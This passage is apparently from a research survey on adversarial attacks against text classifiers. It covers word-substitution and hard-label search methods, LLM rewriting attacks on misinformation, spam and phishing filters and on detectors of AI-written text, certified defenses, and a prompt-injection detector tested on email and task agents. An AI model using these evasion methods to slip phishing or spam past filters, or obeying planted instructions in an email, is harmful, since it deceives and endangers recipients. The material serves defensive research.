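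Inserting words makes the attack stronger. On Amazon reviews, BAE reduced BERT's accuracy from 96% to 36% by only replacing words, and to 14% when it could replace a word and also insert one beside it. The sentence encoder scored the texts with insertions as closer to the originals, but readers identified their sentiment slightly less often (82.4% of the time, compared with 84.6%) and found them less natural. An inserted word leaves all the original words in place, which raises the encoder's score even if the new word changes the tone.

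CLARE (2021) adds a third operation that replaces two neighboring words with one. It could shorten "brilliant concert" to "recital", which reads naturally but loses the praise.

### Attacks that see only the label

None of these rankings works if the classifier returns only a label, because deleting a single word seldom changes it. In 2020, Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi (2020), in *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting*, reversed the direction of the search. Their attack starts with a heavily altered text that the classifier already gets wrong and moves back toward the original. It looks for the text x′ that maximizes

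similarity(x, x′), provided that the label of x′ is wrong

This is the minimum-distance problem if distance is defined as 1 minus similarity. The procedure also resembles Lowd and Meek's method for yes/no features, which undid unnecessary changes to a message the classifier had accepted.

The attack has three stages:

1. It replaces randomly chosen words with random synonyms until the label changes, up to a limit of 30% of the words.
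2. It restores the original words one at a time, starting with those that raise the similarity most, for as long as the label stays wrong.
3. It looks for closer synonyms for the words that are still different.

The 30% limit would allow only two changes to the eight-word library notice. Without the limit, the random start might be "The archive stages a splendid gig on Friday", which the classifier labels "other". The attacker restores "library", "hosts" and "concert", and the label stays wrong each time. Restoring "brilliant" would bring back the label "event", so the attacker keeps "splendid" as the only change.

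A different order can lead to a worse result. If the attacker restores "brilliant" first and then "library", "stages" and "gig" remain. Restoring either one would correct the label, so both changes stay. The third stage can still replace "stages" with the closer "presents", but it won't find the one-change solution because it only works on words that still differ from the original.

Maheshwary and colleagues used a genetic algorithm for the third stage. Unlike the earlier genetic attack, it selects versions by their similarity to the original, which the attacker can compute without querying the classifier. The attacker must still query the classifier with each new version to check that it is mislabeled.

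In *HQA-Attack*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured what each stage of their word-substitution attack contributes. They attacked a small neural network that reads whole words, and measured similarity as the cosine between sentence vectors.

| | Random start | After restoring words, without a search for closer synonyms | Full attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, words changed | 31.0% | 3.9% | 3.3% |
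| IMDB, similarity | 0.35 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| AG News, words changed | 43.5% | 11.3% | 8.8% |
| AG News, similarity | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.83 |

Restoring original words accounts for most of the improvement, but it can take many queries. With n changed words, it takes about n queries if the first word tried can always be restored, and n(n + 1)/2 if only the last word tried can be. For 40 changed words, that is between 40 and 820 queries.

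### SSPAttack, HQA-Attack and LBA

Three later attacks are designed to use fewer queries in the third stage. *SSPAttack*, by Liu, Xu and colleagues, draws five random synonyms for a changed word and picks one that keeps the label wrong, called the anchor. It then considers only synonyms closer to the anchor than to the original word, since these are more likely to keep the label wrong too. It tries them in order of similarity to the original word and keeps the first that works.

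HQA-Attack also begins with five random synonyms and keeps the one that gives the most similar text with a wrong label. It then uses the sentence encoder, without querying the classifier, to compare that word with five of its own synonyms and estimate which direction in the space of word vectors increases similarity. It uses its remaining queries for that word to test synonyms in that direction. It also recalculates the order for restoring words after each restoration, because the best next word depends on the current text.

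Both attacks settle one word at a time. Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *LBA*, argue that this can rule out good combinations early, as in the example where restoring "brilliant" first left two changes. Their attack, LBA, samples combinations instead. At each step it picks one of the positions changed in the initial text, whether or not it has changed that position since, and proposes a random synonym there. It decides whether to accept the proposal by comparing the new text with the current one on

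π(x′) = A(x′) × Q(x′)

A is higher for positions where changes often accompanied a wrong label in earlier queries. Q combines similarity, grammar, perplexity and the number of words changed, which gets half the weight. LBA is more likely to accept better proposals, but it sometimes accepts a worse one, which lets it escape dead ends. It queries the classifier only about accepted proposals.

The table gives the average similarity and perturbation rate for attacks on BERT classifiers. The SSPAttack paper doesn't state a query budget for its main results, and the original HQA-Attack tests allowed 1,000 queries. Guo and colleagues ran HQA-Attack and LBA with the same three budgets, and the last two columns show their results at the largest.

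| Dataset | SSPAttack, own test | HQA-Attack, own test | HQA-Attack, Guo and colleagues' test | LBA, same test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotten Tomatoes | 0.74, 10.6% | 0.74, 11.1% | 0.87, 14.4% (150 queries) | 0.87, 12.1% |
| AG News | 0.73, 10.1% | 0.74, 11.0% | 0.86, 14.9% (300 queries) | 0.87, 12.7% |
| Yelp | 0.84, 5.3% | 0.82, 6.8% | 0.90, 12.9% (600 queries) | 0.94, 6.6% |
| IMDB | 0.91, 2.5% | 0.89, 3.6% | 0.93, 10.1% (1,000 queries) | 0.98, 3.7% |

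Only the last two columns allow a fair comparison. HQA-Attack had 1,000 queries per IMDB review in both tests, yet it changed 3.6% of the words in one and 10.1% in the other. Part of the gap may be because Guo and colleagues counted the queries needed for the random start. They also used different reviews and a different copy of BERT. The columns therefore don't show whether SSPAttack is better than LBA.

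In the shared test, LBA's advantage is clear on long texts but small on short texts with the largest query budget. The advantage grows when fewer queries are allowed. With 100 queries per news article, HQA-Attack changed 33.7% of the words and LBA changed 14.3%. With 50 queries per Rotten Tomatoes sentence, HQA-Attack changed 25.2% and LBA changed 14.0%.

Access to the classifier's scores didn't help TextFooler much under these small query budgets. With 50 queries, it succeeded on 13.7% of Rotten Tomatoes sentences, while the hard-label attacks, which all shared the same random start, succeeded on 90.7%. With 150 queries, the rates were 73.2% and 94.6%. TextFooler uses some of its queries to rank words and rejects texts that fall below its similarity limit, whereas a hard-label attack counts as successful even if its final text is far from the original.

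Some of those successes aren't valid. Guo and colleagues asked GPT-4o to label the texts that LBA had produced with the smallest budgets. GPT-4o gave the original label to 91.9% of the altered IMDB reviews, close to its 93.3% accuracy on unaltered ones. On Rotten Tomatoes, the figure fell from 91.5% before the attack to 66.2% after it. The Rotten Tomatoes texts are short sentences, with few words that can change without affecting the meaning.

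None of the three papers tested a spam or phishing filter. SSPAttack and HQA-Attack targeted classifiers of reviews, news topics and questions, and models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. Both also attacked commercial text analysis services from Google and Alibaba, using 100 film-review sentences. With 350 queries per sentence, HQA-Attack changed about 7% of the words on Google's service and 6% on Alibaba's. LBA targeted classifiers of reviews and news, some of them large language models. With 50 queries per sentence, its attacks on GPT-4o's labels for Rotten Tomatoes reviews succeeded 71.7% of the time and changed 19.8% of the words.

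These attacks may be harder to start against spam filters. A few random synonyms often change a classifier's label for the sentiment of a review, but they can make an email look more like spam if the filter has learned to associate unusual words with spam, as Lowd and Meek's filters had with random dictionary words. The random start would then fail more often, and when it failed, the later stages would have nothing to improve.

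### The cost of queries

The number of queries TextFooler makes grows roughly in proportion to the length of the text, at two to eight per word. An attacker who wants to send many messages can make fewer queries per message by doing some of the work in advance. In *Minimizing Queries, Maximizing Impact*, Enhos, Wein and Alfeld (2025) built a dictionary of replacements that had often changed the label of a film review. They scored each replacement on how often it worked, how much it changed the classifier's confidence, how little it changed the meaning, and its estimated influence on the decision. The attack applies the highest-scoring replacements to a new text until the label changes, then undoes any that were unnecessary.

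The attack succeeded 99.7% of the time with an average of 27.5 queries per text, 30% fewer than TextFooler. This average excludes building the dictionary. Enhos and colleagues estimate that a full dictionary for IMDB involves scoring about 250,000 replacements. If each took one query to the target, the attacker would have to alter about 21,000 texts, saving 12 queries on each, to make up for the queries used to build the dictionary. Building it on a similar classifier avoids those queries, provided that the same replacements also work on the target.

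Enhos and colleagues also turned the dictionary into a defense, which replaces suspicious words with their likely originals before classification.

An attacker can avoid querying the target by developing the text against a substitute classifier, but TextFooler's texts transfer poorly. Jin and colleagues gave BERT altered film reviews that had fooled two simpler neural networks. BERT labelled 88% to 90% of them correctly, almost the same share as for unaltered reviews. TextFooler stops as soon as the label changes, so it doesn't try to fool the substitute by more than the minimum.

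An attacker who has the whole model can add a margin to the search. SemAttack uses the gradient to minimize

size of the change + c × max(score of the true label − highest other score, −κ)

The constant c sets the weight given to success relative to keeping the change small. If κ is 0, the second term stops falling once the label is wrong. A larger κ makes the attack continue until the wrong label leads by κ, which brings it closer to a maximum-confidence attack. SemAttack chooses replacements from typos, WordNet synonyms and words that BERT represents similarly in the same context. Wang and colleagues report that its texts kept a success rate above 90% in two settings where the attacker had no access to the target's internals, although they don't attribute this to the margin κ alone.

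### Upper and lower bounds on the smallest change

A successful attack proves that the smallest change that works is no larger than the one it found. In the library example, TextFooler's two replacements show that the minimum is at most two, but it is actually one. An attacker could find the minimum by trying every way to replace one word, then every way to replace two, and so on, but this quickly becomes impractical. With five replaceable words and 50 synonyms each, there are 250 ways to replace one word and 25,000 ways to replace two.

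Against BERT on IMDB, TextFooler changed an average of 6.1% of the words, while Maheshwary and colleagues' attack changed 3.1% without using the classifier's scores. TextFooler's stricter limits explain part of the difference. When Jin and colleagues removed its sentence similarity check, TextFooler changed 4.0%.

For the same reason, a failed attack doesn't prove that a message is safe, so it is hard to judge a defense by testing it with attacks. Alzantot and colleagues retrained their classifier on 1,000 altered reviews, and it learned to label nearly all of them correctly, but a new search succeeded as often as before. In the SSPAttack paper, classifiers with adversarial training were only 6% to 20% accurate under attack.

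Certified methods prove that no permitted combination of substitutions can change the label of a given message, which gives a lower bound on the smallest successful change. If a certificate rules out every change of up to two words and an attack succeeds with five, the smallest successful change is between three and five words.

For a filter that adds up word weights, the proof is simple. Suppose the constant is −0.5, the filter blocks messages that score above 0, and three words have these options:

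| Position | Weights of the permitted words | Lowest |
|---|---|---|
| First word | 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Second word | 0.5, 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Third word | 0.3, 0.2, −0.1 | −0.1 |

The lowest possible score is −0.5 + 0.6 + 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.4, so the filter blocks all 18 combinations. The calculation needs only the lowest weight at each position, however many combinations there are.

Interval bound propagation extends this idea to neural networks. For each position, it finds the smallest and largest values that each number in the word's vector can take across the permitted words. It then calculates the range of every number in each later layer, up to the final score. If a layer computes Wx + b and its inputs lie within r of their midpoints m, the outputs lie within |W|r of Wm + b, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. If the lowest possible final score is still above the threshold,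 no combination of permitted words can get the message through.

The ranges are usually wider than necessary because the method does not account for how the numbers are related. If two units in a layer both equal x, which can be anything from 0 to 1, their difference is always 0, but the method gives a range of −1 to 1. Such errors grow from layer to layer, and for an ordinary network the final range is often too wide to prove anything. Researchers therefore train the network to keep its worst possible score on the correct side of the threshold.

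Robin Jia and colleagues did this in 2019 with small networks and substitutions from counter-fitted vectors. Under attack, their networks were 75% accurate on IMDB reviews, compared with 8% for normally trained networks and 35% for networks trained on randomly altered reviews. The networks that Jin and colleagues attacked were about 90% accurate on unaltered IMDB reviews, so a certified filter may make many more mistakes on ordinary text in exchange for its guarantee. The two studies used different set-ups, and the exact loss of accuracy depends on the network and the permitted words.

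Randomized smoothing treats the classifier as a sealed box. It makes many copies of the message, replaces each word in each copy with a random choice from that word's synonym set, and takes a majority vote of the resulting labels. Changing one word of the message changes the vote only a little, because the old and new words have many synonyms in common. If all the sets are the same size and the sets for the old and new word i share a fraction oᵢ of their members, the share of votes for a label can't fall by more than

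1 − o₁ × o₂ × … × o_R

after R words have changed. Suppose 95% of the copies get the label "spam" and every overlap is at least 0.8. One change leaves at least 75% of the votes and two leave at least 59%, but after three the guaranteed share is only 46%. The certificate therefore covers any two substitutions. To cover all permitted substitutions at once, the guaranteed share has to stay above half even when every replaceable word changes.

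This works with large models such as BERT, for which interval bounds become too loose. However, the filter has to classify each message many times, often thousands, and the guarantee holds only with high probability because the filter estimates the vote from a sample. Accuracy can also drop, because the classifier votes only on versions of the message with random synonyms swapped in, which blur distinctions it could otherwise use.

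Both kinds of certificate apply only to the substitutions on the defender's list, so they don't cover misspellings, inserted words or rephrased sentences. They also guarantee only that the label stays the same, not that it is correct, so they don't help with spam that the filter already misses.

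## Rewriting whole messages with language models

Certificates for word substitutions need a list of permitted synonyms, and nobody can list every way to rewrite a whole message. A language model asked to rephrase the library notice might write "Join us at the library this Friday for superb live music". The new sentence is fluent without a grammar checker or a limit on perplexity. But it shares only three words with the original, so its Jaccard index is 0.19 and its edit distance is large. The attacker has to judge closeness by meaning and by whether the new text still does its job, as this one does by telling readers what is on, where and when.

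Fluent rewrites used to be harder to produce. In 2018, Mohit Iyyer and colleagues trained a network to rephrase single sentences to fit a chosen grammatical pattern, but it could produce nonsense when the pattern didn't suit the sentence. DIPPER, which Kalpesh Krishna and colleagues presented in 2023, rephrases whole paragraphs and lets the user set how much the wording and order change. Both are specialized models trained on paraphrases. A current language model can rephrase text on request, simplify it, or change its tone.

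### A rewriter guided by the classifier

Przybyła, McGill and Saggion (2024), in *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models*, combined such a rewriter with feedback from the classifier. Their score-based attack, TREPAT, works in four steps:

1. It splits the text into sentences or phrases, because small language models tend to leave things out when they rephrase long passages.
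2. A language model rephrases each piece.
3. The attack lines up each rewrite with the original, using the same method that computes edit distance but on words instead of characters, and lists the differences as separate changes.
4. It tries these changes in combination, keeping the five most promising versions at each stage, until the label changes. If it runs out of changes, the language model rephrases the best version so far.

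One example is the sentence "The recent rise of food prices is resulting in widespread discontent". The model's rewrite replaces "rise of" with "surge in", "is resulting in" with "has caused", and "discontent" with "unease". The attack can apply these three changes in any combination, so a single rewrite provides seven altered versions to try. Two of the changes replace several words at once, which an attack that swaps single words can't do.

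TREPAT rejects any change that covers more than a third of the text. It also rejects changes that only add or delete words, which are often leftovers from a phrase that the model moved elsewhere. It doesn't check similarity with a sentence encoder during the search, but the researchers measured similarity afterwards.

They allowed 50 queries per text because they estimated that social media sites accept between 10 and 100 posts a day from one user. The table shows the results against BERT classifiers. "Whole rewrites" is a simpler version of TREPAT that submits the rephrased pieces without separating the changes. Both similarity scores range from 0 to 1.

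| Texts (average length) | Attack | Success rate | Similarity of meaning | Similarity of characters | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda (24 words) | BERT-Attack | 34.6% | 0.72 | 0.92 | 40 |
| | Whole rewrites | 56.3% | 0.54 | 0.46 | 26 |
| | Separate changes | 38.7% | 0.71 | 0.82 | 28 |
| Factual claims with evidence (41 words) | BERT-Attack | 30.9% | 0.76 | 0.97 | 47 |
| | Whole rewrites | 64.4% | 0.73 | 0.78 | 25 |
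| | Separate changes | 44.4% | 0.82 | 0.92 | 34 |
| Rumors on Twitter (320 words) | BERT-Attack | 5.3% | 0.53 | 0.97 | 49 |
| | Whole rewrites | 17.1% | 0.69 | 0.75 | 45 |
| | Separate changes | 14.2% | 0.87 | 0.94 | 45 |
| Partisan news articles (709 words) | BERT-Attack | 0% | – | – | 50 |
| | Whole rewrites | 30.0% | 0.90 | 0.98 | 38 |
| | Separate changes | 18.5% | 0.94 | 0.99 | 44 |

Whole rewrites changed the classifier's label most often on all four kinds of text, but they strayed further from the original than separate changes did. The gap in meaning was largest for the short propaganda texts. Whole rewrites of news articles still scored highly for similarity in meaning, probably because the attack rephrased only a few sentences of each article.

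BERT-Attack failed on every article because it ranks words by deleting them one at a time, which would take about 700 queries. With random ranking, it succeeded on 11% of the articles. TREPAT's advantage therefore depends partly on the query budget. At 250 queries per text, another word-swapping attack began to catch up.

Six language models with 1 billion to 9 billion parameters, all small by current standards, produced similar results, and none was best on every task. Classifiers larger than BERT weren't consistently harder to fool.

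Two linguists compared TREPAT's texts with those from the strongest competing attack for each task and classifier, without knowing which was which. When they had a preference, they chose TREPAT's version as closer in meaning 64% to 75% of the time, depending on the task. They preferred its fluency 40% to 59% of the time. The model sometimes repeated words, as in "belief beliefs", and tended to replace crude or sensitive wording with euphemisms that didn't fit the text.

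These success rates count a change of label in either direction, so they don't show how often a false story would get past a filter. The attack also needs the classifier's numerical score, which a social media user normally can't see. Przybyła and colleagues kept this requirement partly so that the method would be useful to the companies that run filters but not to people trying to evade them.

### Moving the queries into training

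An attacker can also use a classifier's feedback to train the rewriter. In *StealthRL*, Ranganath and Ramesh (2026) did this against detectors of AI-written text. They rewarded a small language model for paraphrases that two detectors scored as human-written and that a sentence encoder scored as similar to the original. The trained model then rewrites each new text once, without querying any detector.

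With each detector's threshold set to flag 1% of human-written texts, four detectors caught an average of 2.4% of the rewritten texts. Two of the four were not used in training, and they caught 0.2% and 8.9%. The enormous number of queries made during training therefore helped the attacker evade detectors it had never queried.

The result probably doesn't carry over fully to spam filters. A detector of AI-written text relies on traces of how a message was written, and a paraphrase can remove those traces without changing the meaning. A spam filter can also use what the sender asks the recipient to do, which a faithful paraphrase keeps.

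To check meaning, Ranganath and Ramesh used a model that estimates whether one text follows from another. They ran it in both directions and kept the lower score, so the check catches details the rewriter left out as well as details it made up. For example, "There is an event at the library on Friday" follows from the library notice, but the notice doesn't follow from the sentence, because the sentence leaves out the concert.

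### Balancing several aims

A rewriting attack has several aims that pull against each other. It should lower the filter's score, keep the meaning, read well and use few queries. Suppose a filter blocks messages that score 0.5 or more, and a language model has produced four versions of a message:

| Version | Filter's score | Similarity to the original |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| B | 0.45 | 0.85 |
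| C | 0.48 | 0.80 |
| D | 0.20 | 0.60 |

Version C is worse than B on both measures, so no attacker has a reason to choose it. The other versions form the Pareto front, the set in which any gain on one measure means a loss on the other. A multi-objective attack searches for this whole set, and the attacker chooses from it at the end. A minimum-distance attacker would pick B, the version closest to the original that evades the classifier. A maximum-confidence attacker would pick D if the minimum similarity were 0.6, but B if it were 0.8.

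Many attacks avoid choosing between their aims by combining them into one number, as LBA does by multiplying its measures. The weights then determine which trade-offs the attack makes, often in ways that are hard to see in the final figures. In the test of TREPAT, the researchers multiplied the success rate by both kinds of similarity. Whole rewrites had the lowest combined score of any attack on propaganda detection, although they changed the label most often.

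Rizzo, Lo Cascio and colleagues (2026), in *Heuristic Quality Assessment of Textual Adversarial Examples*, designed a separate checking module that works with any attack. It scores the altered text from 0 to 1 on several measures of quality, such as grammar and meaning. It then adds up how far each score falls short of 1 and accepts the text if the total is below a limit. For example, scores of 0.90, 0.87 and 0.81 give a total of 0.10 + 0.13 + 0.19 = 0.42.

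Contrary to their argument, adding up the shortfalls doesn't fully stop high scores on some measures from making up for a low score on another. A text with two perfect scores and a 0.58 for meaning also has a distance of 0.42, so the module would treat it as equally good. A defender or researcher who needs the meaning to survive should set a separate minimum for the meaning score.

### Altered message or new message

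Enough insertions and deletions can turn any text into any other, so the term "perturbation" is useful only if a limit on change rules out most other texts. A limit on the number of edits works for misspellings and swapped words, but a limit loose enough to allow free rewriting also allows texts on completely different subjects.

A limit on semantic similarity does exclude those, but it doesn't establish that one message is a rewrite of the other. Two people who separately write a notice for the same concert will produce texts with nearly the same meaning, and no similarity measure could distinguish that pair from an original and its rewrite. The limit therefore defines a group of messages with similar content. A successful attack shows that the filter recognizes this content in some wordings but not others, which is more a failure to generalize from its training examples than a sensitivity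 to small changes.

The minimum distance is also harder to interpret with free rewriting, because the closest successful text depends on how many rewrites the attacker generated and which encoder measured them. When an attack uses a fixed list of synonyms, a researcher can say which texts it could have produced. TREPAT is a compromise. It takes its changes from a full rewrite but applies them one at a time, so the number of changes is still a meaningful measure of how much the text was altered.

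Some attacks don't start from an original message. Tan, Li and Zhao (2026), in *AgentPhishing*, generated new phishing emails and improved the generator with feedback from the system under attack. To keep the emails realistic, they had a language model judge whether a sample was plausible, coherent and natural, and they rejected any version of the generator that scored too low. Such a test can be a serious threat assessment, but it doesn't measure evasion by small changes because there is no original message to compare the emails with.

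### Results on phishing email

Studies of phishing and language models often mix three kinds of message: emails a model wrote from scratch, existing emails a model reworded, and emails an attacker improved using a detector's responses. A detector may do well on one kind and badly on another.

*A Lightweight Defense Mechanism against Next Generation of Phishing Emails* (2026) found that phishing emails written from scratch by language models resemble legitimate emails more than traditional phishing does, as measured by the cosine similarity of their TF-IDF vectors. The similarity makes them more likely to get past a filter that relies on vocabulary, but the comparison doesn't measure how many do.

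*SoK* (2025), a survey of machine-written phishing, provides more direct evidence by testing ten detectors. It scores them by the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect classification and 0 for guessing. Nine of the ten scored lower on machine-written collections than on human-written ones. The best detector on human-written phishing fell from 0.78 to 0.53, while the tenth, a weak detector, rose from 0.22 to 0.27. Some of the machine-written collections contain reworded emails. The collections also differ in other ways, so the lower scores aren't necessarily due to who wrote the messages.

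A detector's performance on one language model's emails is a poor guide to its performance on another's. When researchers kept the instructions the same and changed only the model that wrote the emails, every detector's results changed. The detector that had done best on human-written phishing caught only 7.4% of the emails written by a DeepSeek model, while another detector caught 87.8% of them.

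Testing the same emails before and after a language model rewords them gives a cleaner comparison. *Next-Generation Phishing* (2024) found that Gmail's spam filter, SpamAssassin and Proofpoint all became notably less accurate on phishing emails after a language model had rephrased them. *Evaluating Adversarial LLM Rewriting Attacks Against NLP-Based Phishing Detectors* (2026) compares rewording with a simple good word attack, which adds harmless words to an email. The detector caught 99.7% of the original phishing emails, 99.0% with harmless words added at the end, 95.9% with them added at the start, and 88.0% after a language model had turned them into polished business emails. Rewording got about three times as many emails past the detector as adding words at the start.

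How freely the model rewords a message also affects detection, though not always in the expected direction. *SoK* reworded 1,600 phishing messages in three ways. The table compares two of these for four of the detectors, again using the Matthews coefficient.

| Detector | Mainly synonyms replaced | Freely reworded |
|---|---|---|
| SecureNet | 0.74 | 0.46 |
| PhishingV3 | 0.66 | 0.45 |
| ScamLLM | 0.57 | 0.01 |
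| SpamAssassin | 0.23 | 0.42 |

Six of the ten detectors did worse on the freely reworded messages and four did better, so a larger change to the text is not always a stronger attack. The freely reworded messages that SecureNet and PhishingV3 missed were 36 to 38 percentage points less likely to mention logging in or an account than those they caught. The researchers conclude that detectors should try to recognize what the sender is asking for instead of relying on the phrases phishers usually use.

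In none of these tests did the rewriter get feedback from the detectors.

*Messages improved using feedback.* Tan and colleagues tested what such feedback adds, although on new messages. Their targets were email agents, language models that read an inbox and decide what to do with each message. Six agents detected every phishing email in a sample from public collections and followed none of the emails' instructions. Many of those emails are around twenty years old and may well have been in the models' training data.

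The researchers then scored each agent's susceptibility from 0 to 1, combining missed phishing, compliance with the emails' requests and classification errors. One agent, built on Qwen3.7-Plus, scored 0.12 on machine-written emails produced without feedback and 0.95 on emails from a generator improved against it. Three other agents also became much more susceptible, while those built on Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash hardly changed. In 180 tests of the improved emails, the agents missed 51 and obeyed 21, so missing a phishing email often did no harm.

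The results depended more on which agent received the emails than on which agent the emails had been tailored to. When a generator designed to work on any agent wrote the phishing emails, four of nine further agents caught fewer than 10% of them and followed the instructions in more than 45%. The other five were much safer. The batches were small, so the percentages are uncertain, but the gap between the strong and weak agents is too wide to be due to chance.

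### Training a detector on rewritten text

A defender can add rewritten messages to the training data. *Next-Generation Phishing* reports that this significantly improved detection of rephrased phishing. The earlier results on misspellings suggest a harder test, in which the attacker searches for new evasions after the retraining.

*Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* includes such a test, for a related problem. Somebody plants an instruction in a web page or document, hoping that an AI agent will read and follow it. The paper's detector, CAD, examines each sentence and removes the ones it considers malicious before the agent sees the text. For each sentence it computes two vectors. One represents the sentence alone, and the other is

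vector of the request and the whole document − vector of the same text without the sentence

The second vector represents what the sentence adds to everything around it, including the user's request. An instruction to send a payment may be normal in one document and out of place in another. A small neural network takes both vectors and estimates the probability that the sentence is malicious.

The researchers trained the network to minimize

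α × (loss on attacked examples) + (1 − α) × (loss on original examples)

The loss measures how wrong the network's answers are, and α is the share of the training weight given to attacked examples. An α of 0.05 gives them 5% of the weight, while an α of 0 trains the detector only on the original examples. A higher α should make the detector more likely to catch reworded instructions, but also to remove harmless sentences that the agent needs.

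The attacked examples came from two methods. The first shifted each number in a malicious sentence's vectors slightly, in the direction that should most mislead the detector according to the gradient, and left the text itself unchanged. Each shift was limited to a quarter of the average size of the numbers in that vector. The second used paraphrases that a language model wrote in seven styles without feedback from the detector.

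All the test attacks were real text. In the adaptive attack, another language model rewrote each planted instruction over six rounds, with feedback after each round on whether the protected agent had followed it. The table gives results for an agent built on GPT-4o-mini in two sets of simulated tasks, with AgentDyn the harder set. "Tasks" is the share of user tasks the agent completed without an attack, and "attacks" is the success rate of the adaptive attack.

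| Detector's training | α | AgentDojo: tasks | AgentDojo: attacks | AgentDyn: tasks | AgentDyn: attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No detector | – | 65.8% | 52.5% | 46.7% | 35.1% |
| Original examples only | 0 | 57.6% | 8.0% | 36.7% | 8.6% |
| Shifted vectors | 0.001 | 58.3% | 7.6% | 27.3% | 10.7% |
| Paraphrases | 0.001 | 58.8% | 8.1% | 27.8% | 10.4% |
| Shifted vectors | 0.01 | 49.4% | 4.2% | 24.7% | 6.9% |
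| Paraphrases | 0.01 | 50.5% | 3.8% | 26.1% | 6.5% |
| Shifted vectors | 0.05 | 44.0% | 2.1% | 7.0% | 2.9% |
| Paraphrases | 0.05 | 41.7% | 0.0% | 3.3% | 1.6% |

The detector provided most of the protection before any adversarial training. In AgentDojo, it already stopped every attack that used a fixed instruction, so adversarial training could help only against the adaptive attack. Both kinds of training helped against that attack by similar amounts. Overall, training on paraphrases tended to preserve slightly more of the agent's usefulness for the same level of security.

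Surprisingly, shifted vectors worked nearly as well as real paraphrases, even though a shifted vector may not correspond to any possible sentence. The researchers suggest that other methods developed for small numerical changes, including certificates, might therefore be useful for text. But a certificate for shifted vectors would cover only paraphrases whose vectors stay within the limit, and the results don't show how many do.

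At an α of 0.05, the detector removed so much harmless text in AgentDyn that the agent completed at most 7% of its tasks. Even at an α of 0.001, task completion fell from 36.7% to about 27%, and attacks succeeded slightly more often. Attacked examples have almost no weight at that setting, so they are unlikely to be the main cause. Every detector with an α above 0 also received three more rounds of training than the detector with an α of 0. Giving that detector the same extra rounds on original examples would have made the comparison fairer.

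The best α also depended on the kind of task. In simulated banking and workplace chat, adversarial training made attacks much less successful with little or no loss of usefulness, but in tasks on the software platform GitHub it greatly reduced usefulness for a modest gain in robustness. A defender would have to choose α using examples of their own traffic.

CAD would need changes to work as a phishing filter. An incoming email doesn't answer a request from the user. Without the request, the detector's agent completed 28.3% of its AgentDyn tasks, compared with 36.7% with it. A mail filter also usually has to accept or block a whole message, so it can't limit the damage from a false alarm by removing one sentence.

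## When an altered message must resemble the original

Attack papers often use the word "similarity" for several things that a sender may want from an altered message. The message must still do its job, which may depend on a link, a payment request or a claim. It must arrive and display correctly. It may also have to avoid alarming the person who reads it. A message can meet some of these requirements and fail others, as four altered versions of a library's concert notice show:

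| Change to the notice | Does its job | Displays correctly | Looks unaltered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two misspelled words and a stray space | Yes | Yes | No |
| "Concert" becomes "meeting" | No, it advertises the wrong event | Yes | Yes |
| A look-alike letter in the web address for bookings | No, the link fails | Yes | Yes |
| A letter that the reader's phone shows as an empty box | Yes | No | No |

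Links, phone numbers and sums of money are easy to protect because a program can check that they are unchanged after the attack. It is much harder to check automatically that a false story still makes the same claim. Display problems depend on the medium. For example, a standard text message holds 160 characters, but only 70 if any character is outside a basic alphabet, so a single look-alike letter can turn one full message into three.

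### Changing the numbers or changing the message

Pierazzi and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, distinguish between two kinds of attack. An attack in feature space alters the numbers that a classifier receives. An attack in problem space alters the real object behind them, such as a program or a message. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022), in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, write these as separate minimization problems:

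feature space: minimize D(x, x′), provided that H(x′) = t

problem space: minimize |T|, provided that H(φ(T(z))) = t and T(z) meets the constraints

Here H is the classifier, t is the label the attacker wants, and D is the distance between the original numbers x and the altered numbers x′. In the problem-space version, z is the original message, T is a sequence of |T| edits, and φ turns a message into numbers. An attacker usually can't reverse φ to turn numbers back into a message, and may find numbers that would fool the classifier but that no message could produce.

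Suppose a classifier has yes/no features for single words and two-word phrases, and gives "brilliant" a weight of 0.6 toward the label "event" and "brilliant concert" a weight of −0.2. Setting only the "brilliant" feature to zero lowers the score by 0.6. No real message contains "brilliant concert" without "brilliant", so removing the word also removes the phrase, which adds back 0.2. If the attacker replaces "brilliant" with "splendid", then "splendid" and "splendid concert" might add 0.1 each, and the real edit lowers the score by only 0.2. Pierazzi and colleagues use the term "side-effect features" for features that change as a by-product of producing a real object.

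They also set conditions for a realistic change, which Dyrmishi and colleagues summarize. For messages, these could mean the following:

| Condition | For a message |
|---|---|
| The attacker can make the change | The sender controls the wording, but not the information that the recipient's mail provider adds |
| The object keeps its meaning or function | The notice still tells people what is on, where and when |
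| The result is plausible to a person who examines it | The text reads like something a library would send |
| The change survives preprocessing | The change is still there after the mail system has cleaned the text |

Attacks that swap words edit the text itself, so they always produce a real message. Few of them test the last condition, though.

Which conditions matter also depends on the attacker. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), Gilmer, Adams and colleagues argued that papers on defenses had mostly studied abstract games unrelated to any specific security concern. They questioned whether a slightly altered input is a different kind of security problem from one made from scratch. They proposed describing attackers by what they must preserve. Some attackers can make only changes that nobody would notice, some can send anything that looks normal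 or carries the right content, and some face no restriction. Morris and colleagues adapted this scheme for text in their four kinds of constraint.

### The case against imperceptible changes

Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?*, count spammers and abusive commenters among the attackers who only need to get their content across. Someone posting an insult needs it to pass the filter and be understood. Readers don't have to believe the text is unaltered, so the attacker gains nothing by hiding the changes. Chen and colleagues therefore treat evading the filter, preserving meaning and using few queries as an attack's main goals, with few edits and good grammar as secondary ones.

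They also complained that most attacks needed hundreds of queries per text and access to the classifier's scores, which a real filter seldom reveals. Many also relied on language models or synonym databases, which some attackers may not have. Of the eleven attack papers they surveyed, two included a fake news task, one included a hate speech task, and none covered spam. The rest attacked only classifiers of reviews, news topics and the like.

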